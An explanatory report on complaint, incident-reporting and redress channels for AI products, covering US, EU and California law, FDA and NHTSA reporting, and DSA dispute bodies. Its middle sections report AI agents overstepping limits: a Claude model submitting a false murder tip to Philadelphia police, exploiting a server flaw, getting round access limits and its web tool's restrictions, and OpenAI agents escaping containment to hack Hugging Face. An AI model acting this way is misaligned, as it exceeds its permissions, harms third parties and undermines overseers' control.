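In November AIQA Global moved from rating organisations to certifying products. Its *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026) announced a "Certified Product Seal". The title suggests that the seal covers how a company runs the AI in its product, but a shopper who sees "certified product" may well assume that somebody tested how well the AI works. AIQA has also published six principles for judging any firm that assesses AI, and the first is independence. To show that it meets these principles, AIQA could publish its fees and the share of applicants it turns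 down, and let an outsider repeat a sample of its assessments.

Other sellers use similar names for different things. Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark* covers the governance and regulatory compliance of products that contain AI. TermScout's *TrustMark™ AI* covers only the AI-related terms of a sales contract, such as who may use the customer's data and who is responsible for security, so a product that often gives wrong answers could qualify if its contract was good enough.

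## Complaint and incident channels for AI products

A low rating may discourage people from buying a bad chatbot, but it doesn't help someone the chatbot has already misled. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that Moffatt could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline, whose policy did not allow claims after the trip, refused to pay.

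Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online in British Columbia, Canada. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's answer. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The case was easier to prove because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, the airline's own website contradicted it, and the loss was a sum of money.

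### Complaints about general chatbots

A person who gets bad medical advice from ChatGPT is in a weaker position than Moffatt. There may be no written policy to compare the answer with, and no obvious way to value the harm in money. As of 2025, OpenAI's terms for American users also required private arbitration for most disputes and limited its liability to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater.

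ChatGPT users can complain to OpenAI's help desk or to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC adds complaints to a database that investigators can search, but it does not settle individual cases. For *People Who Say They're Experiencing AI Psychosis Beg the FTC for Help* (2025), WIRED obtained 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT and were filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Most were about ordinary problems, such as hard-to-cancel subscriptions. In seven, people alleged that the chatbot had contributed to delusions, paranoia or a spiritual crisis. Some people said they wrote to the FTC because they could not reach anyone at OpenAI.

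Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by then, so 200 complaints give almost no idea of how often it does harm. Few users would think to write to the FTC about a chatbot, and a person with a delusion is unlikely to blame the software that agrees with them. In one of the seven cases, a mother in Utah complained on behalf of her son, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him to stop taking his medicine.

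In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they check the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Complaints can help investigators decide what to ask in an inquiry like this, but the people who complain get no decision on their own cases.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026 an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who later found it in the site's records.

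Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the police were angry that they had not heard for months. On 9 October, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), which described this case and others. Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool.

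People in Philadelphia could be affected without being Anthropic customers. The police had no account with the company, no record of a conversation and no sign that the tip came from an AI model. If detectives had followed up the tip and contacted the victim's family, the family would have had even less information. Only Anthropic's records could connect the tip to Claude, so a complaint desk would have been useless until the company found the problem and told the people concerned.

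Anthropic's report gave the police an explanation and warned other developers that an AI agent working on random web pages may submit real forms. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. But Anthropic decided what to disclose. It left out some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without that information outsiders can't check Anthropic's statement that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

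### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law to require incident reports from developers of the largest AI models. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

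The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls counts if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

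A false tip that harmed nobody is far below these thresholds. According to the state, a much more serious event in 2026 was also below them, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill instead.

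The decision on the hack is awkward for a law meant to give the government evidence about AI risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, defends SB 53 as a first step because it provides such evidence. The report also says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A lower reporting threshold would bring in more near misses, which offer lessons without the harm of a disaster, but the state would need staff to sort through them.

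California may yet tighten its rules. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

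New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A shorter deadline helps if a company already knows about a problem, but the 72 hours start only when it learns of the incident or has reason to believe it happened. If Anthropic had discovered the false tip on 5 October, telling the police on 7 October would have met even this deadline. To shorten the 81 days, a law would have to require developers to monitor what their models do and report what they find.

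The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Hiring software that illegally rejects women could therefore cause a serious incident without physically injuring anyone. But the duty to report serious incidents applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which excludes most everyday uses of a chatbot.

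The developer must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. The developer must also investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authority, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This limit on alterations matters more for AI than for a faulty pump, because a hospital can keep the pump for inspection, while a developer could replace a model overnight and leave investigators with nothing to examine.

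If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, most reports will go to the EU's central AI Office, as Orrick explains. This should make it easier to notice when the same fault occurs in several countries. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", even if no one has used the model in a high-risk system.

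Like the Act's other high-risk requirements, these duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of how well this reporting works. The European Commission has drafted a form and guidance for companies, which its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* presents as a way to detect risks early and build public trust.

### Who gets an answer

| Channel | Who can use it | Deadline | Does the person harmed get an answer? |
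|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers must report; the public may | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers must report | 72 hours | No |
| AI Act, serious incidents | Developers of high-risk systems must report | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No |
| AI Act, complaint to an authority | Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act | None | Not necessarily |
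| AI Act, right to an explanation | A person whom a high-risk system's output has seriously affected | None | Yes, from the organisation that used the system |
| EU data protection law | A person whose data a company holds | One month for the company; three months for news from the authority | Yes |

Most of these laws set up communication between developers and governments. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries. The AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank, as it does for pilots who report to NASA. But the person harmed may never learn that a report exists.

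The AI Act lets anyone complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not require it to decide each one or award compensation. Under the Act's right to an explanation, a rejected job applicant will be able to ask the employer what part the AI system played and the main reasons for the decision. The explanation does not overturn the decision, but it can help the applicant bring a discrimination claim.

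European data protection law already gives people a firmer right to a reply, including people who have never used the product. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb used it to complain on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The law requires personal data to be accurate, so the data protection authority has a rule to apply. The law would be much less help to someone who received a wrong answer about tax, because that answer makes no false statement about a person.

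### AI devices in an older reporting system

Medical devices that use AI have been subject to the FDA's reporting rules for years. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 such devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 to 2023. It found 943 reports about them in the agency's public database, nearly all concerning a handful of products.

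Most of these devices therefore had no reports. They may be very safe, but it is at least as likely that nobody recognised their failures. If software misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, neither the doctor nor the patient has reason to suspect the software.

Babic and colleagues also argue that the FDA's reporting categories of malfunction, injury and death fit AI badly. An AI system can run exactly as its developer intended and still give poor advice about patients who differ from those in its training data. A doctor may not consider this a malfunction, and one mistaken result cannot show that the system is less accurate for a whole group of patients. To find that out, a hospital has to compare many results with what later happened to the patients.

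*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI medical devices had been involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation. So companies and regulators do find faults, often quickly, though a recall may concern a part of the device unrelated to AI.

### Crashes of automated and assisted cars

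A car crash is much easier to notice than a missed tumour. Since June 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has had a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

NHTSA's first figures covered 392 crashes of cars with Level 2 assistance from July 2021 to mid-May 2022. Tesla accounted for 273 and Honda for 90. NHTSA warned readers not to rank carmakers by these numbers, because they were not adjusted for how many cars each company had sold or how far people drove them. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers may hear about a crash only if the owner complains.

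The reports have been more useful for finding hazards than for comparing companies. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in fog, sun glare or other conditions that reduced visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Four crashes were too few to show how dangerous the driver-assistance system was overall, but because all four happened in poor visibility, engineers knew which conditions to examine.

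A legal duty to report does not ensure honest reports. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. It then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later paid a $1.5 million penalty. Investigators could establish what had happened because there was video of the crash. For a harmful conversation with a chatbot, the equivalent evidence would be the developer's own logs.

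In August 2025 NHTSA also began looking into why Tesla had submitted some reports months late. Under a relaxed version of the order, in effect since June 2025, companies have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and no longer have to report some minor crashes of cars with Level 2 assistance. This saves work, but the agency loses some reports that might have revealed a fault before anyone was hurt.

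Crash reports are more informative when a company also publishes its mileage, as Waymo does for its driverless taxis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, compared the taxis' crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers on similar roads and found that the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Outsiders can question the choice of roads and drivers for the comparison, but they have published figures to examine. No chatbot developer publishes comparable figures on harm per conversation.

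### Databases built from the news

Reporting laws don't cover many failures of AI products. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) points out that most countries have no legal duty to report AI incidents, no standard way to classify them and no set procedure for handling them. Two public databases are meant to fill this gap, and they rely mostly on news stories.

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can send its editors a link to a published account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The editors decide whether the event qualifies and group accounts of the same event together. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, started its own monitor in 2023. It uses software to search a huge number of news articles every day for AI incidents, so it is faster and covers more than the database but is more likely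 to misclassify a story.

Both are open to people who are not customers of the company concerned, and both name products. A developer planning a system to detect benefit fraud can look up how earlier ones went wrong. That was the original purpose of the AI Incident Database, which was inspired by aviation.

The databases are poor measures of how much harm AI does. The Stanford *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. More people were using AI, and more journalists were writing about it, so the number would probably have risen even if products had become safer. Incidents are also counted equally regardless of scale, so the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, counts the same as a single embarrassing answer from a chatbot.

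Journalists tend to report harms that are dramatic, new or easy to explain. A job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software usually does not know it, and so cannot tell a journalist. The false tip in Philadelphia would be missing from both databases if Anthropic had not disclosed it, because there would have been no news story to collect.

The OECD has proposed a common reporting form with 29 items, seven of them compulsory, and the Commission wants its own reports to be compatible with the OECD's work. A shared form would let researchers combine legal reports with news stories and see which kinds of harm each source misses, but it would not by itself lead anyone to file a report.

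### Outside review of platforms' decisions

Social media provides the closest working test of outside redress for automated decisions. Platforms use software to remove posts and suspend accounts on a scale that human staff could not match. Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a user who disagrees with a decision can ask an independent dispute body to review it, free or for a nominal fee. Hughes, who runs one of these bodies, discusses Article 21 in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026).

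So far, platforms handle most appeals themselves. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems in the law's first two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. That is nearly 50 million corrections, far more than any outside body could make. The reversal rate also suggests that the original decisions were often careless, although people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

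Hughes's organisation, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, and about 12,400 were within its remit. In each of these it asks the platform for the disputed post and checks the decision against the platform's own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the results:

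| Type of decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the platform, after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| For the user, after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the user, by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision. In one case, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although the picture was blurred as the rules required. The centre ruled for the photographer, and Meta restored the photo about three months after the complaint.

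The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. Like the British ombudsman's uphold rate, this figure covers only disputes that people chose to take further, and it may not be representative even of those. Account suspensions made up 44% of eligible cases, but platforms supplied the evidence in so few of them that the centre reviewed fewer than 150. It ruled for the user in 35% of those, compared with 52% for removed posts and 63% for posts that users wanted the platform to take down. If the centre had reviewed each type of case in proportion to its share of disputes, and these rates had held, the overall figure would have been about 49%.

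The missing evidence is a bigger problem than the exact rate. In some cases, platforms told the centre they could not find the post that had led to a suspension. According to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, though YouTube has since sent some content. A user who wins by default gets no independent judgement on whether the suspension was fair, and may still not get the account back.

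Platforms must engage with the dispute bodies in good faith, but they don't have to obey even a fully reasoned decision. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights thought it should in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did in about 13%. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and under 7% against Meta. In Britain, by contrast, a bank must pay when a customer accepts the financial ombudsman's decision.

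Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so all of them have an interest in the system's growth. The dispute bodies also have a financial incentive to favour users. Platforms bear the costs, but users choose where to complain, so a body that often rules for users could attract more cases. This could bias decisions against the platforms that pay, the opposite of the bias that an issuer-pays arrangement can produce.

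A similar body for chatbots would have one advantage, because the user normally has a copy of the conversation, while a user suspended from a platform may not know which post led to the suspension. But dispute bodies can judge moderation because platforms publish rules about what people may post. Few developers make such definite promises about their chatbots' answers, so a reviewer would first need a standard for deciding which mistakes deserve a remedy. The reviewer would also need the power to obtain the developer's logs, and some way to act for people who, like the police in Philadelphia, do not know that an AI system was involved.
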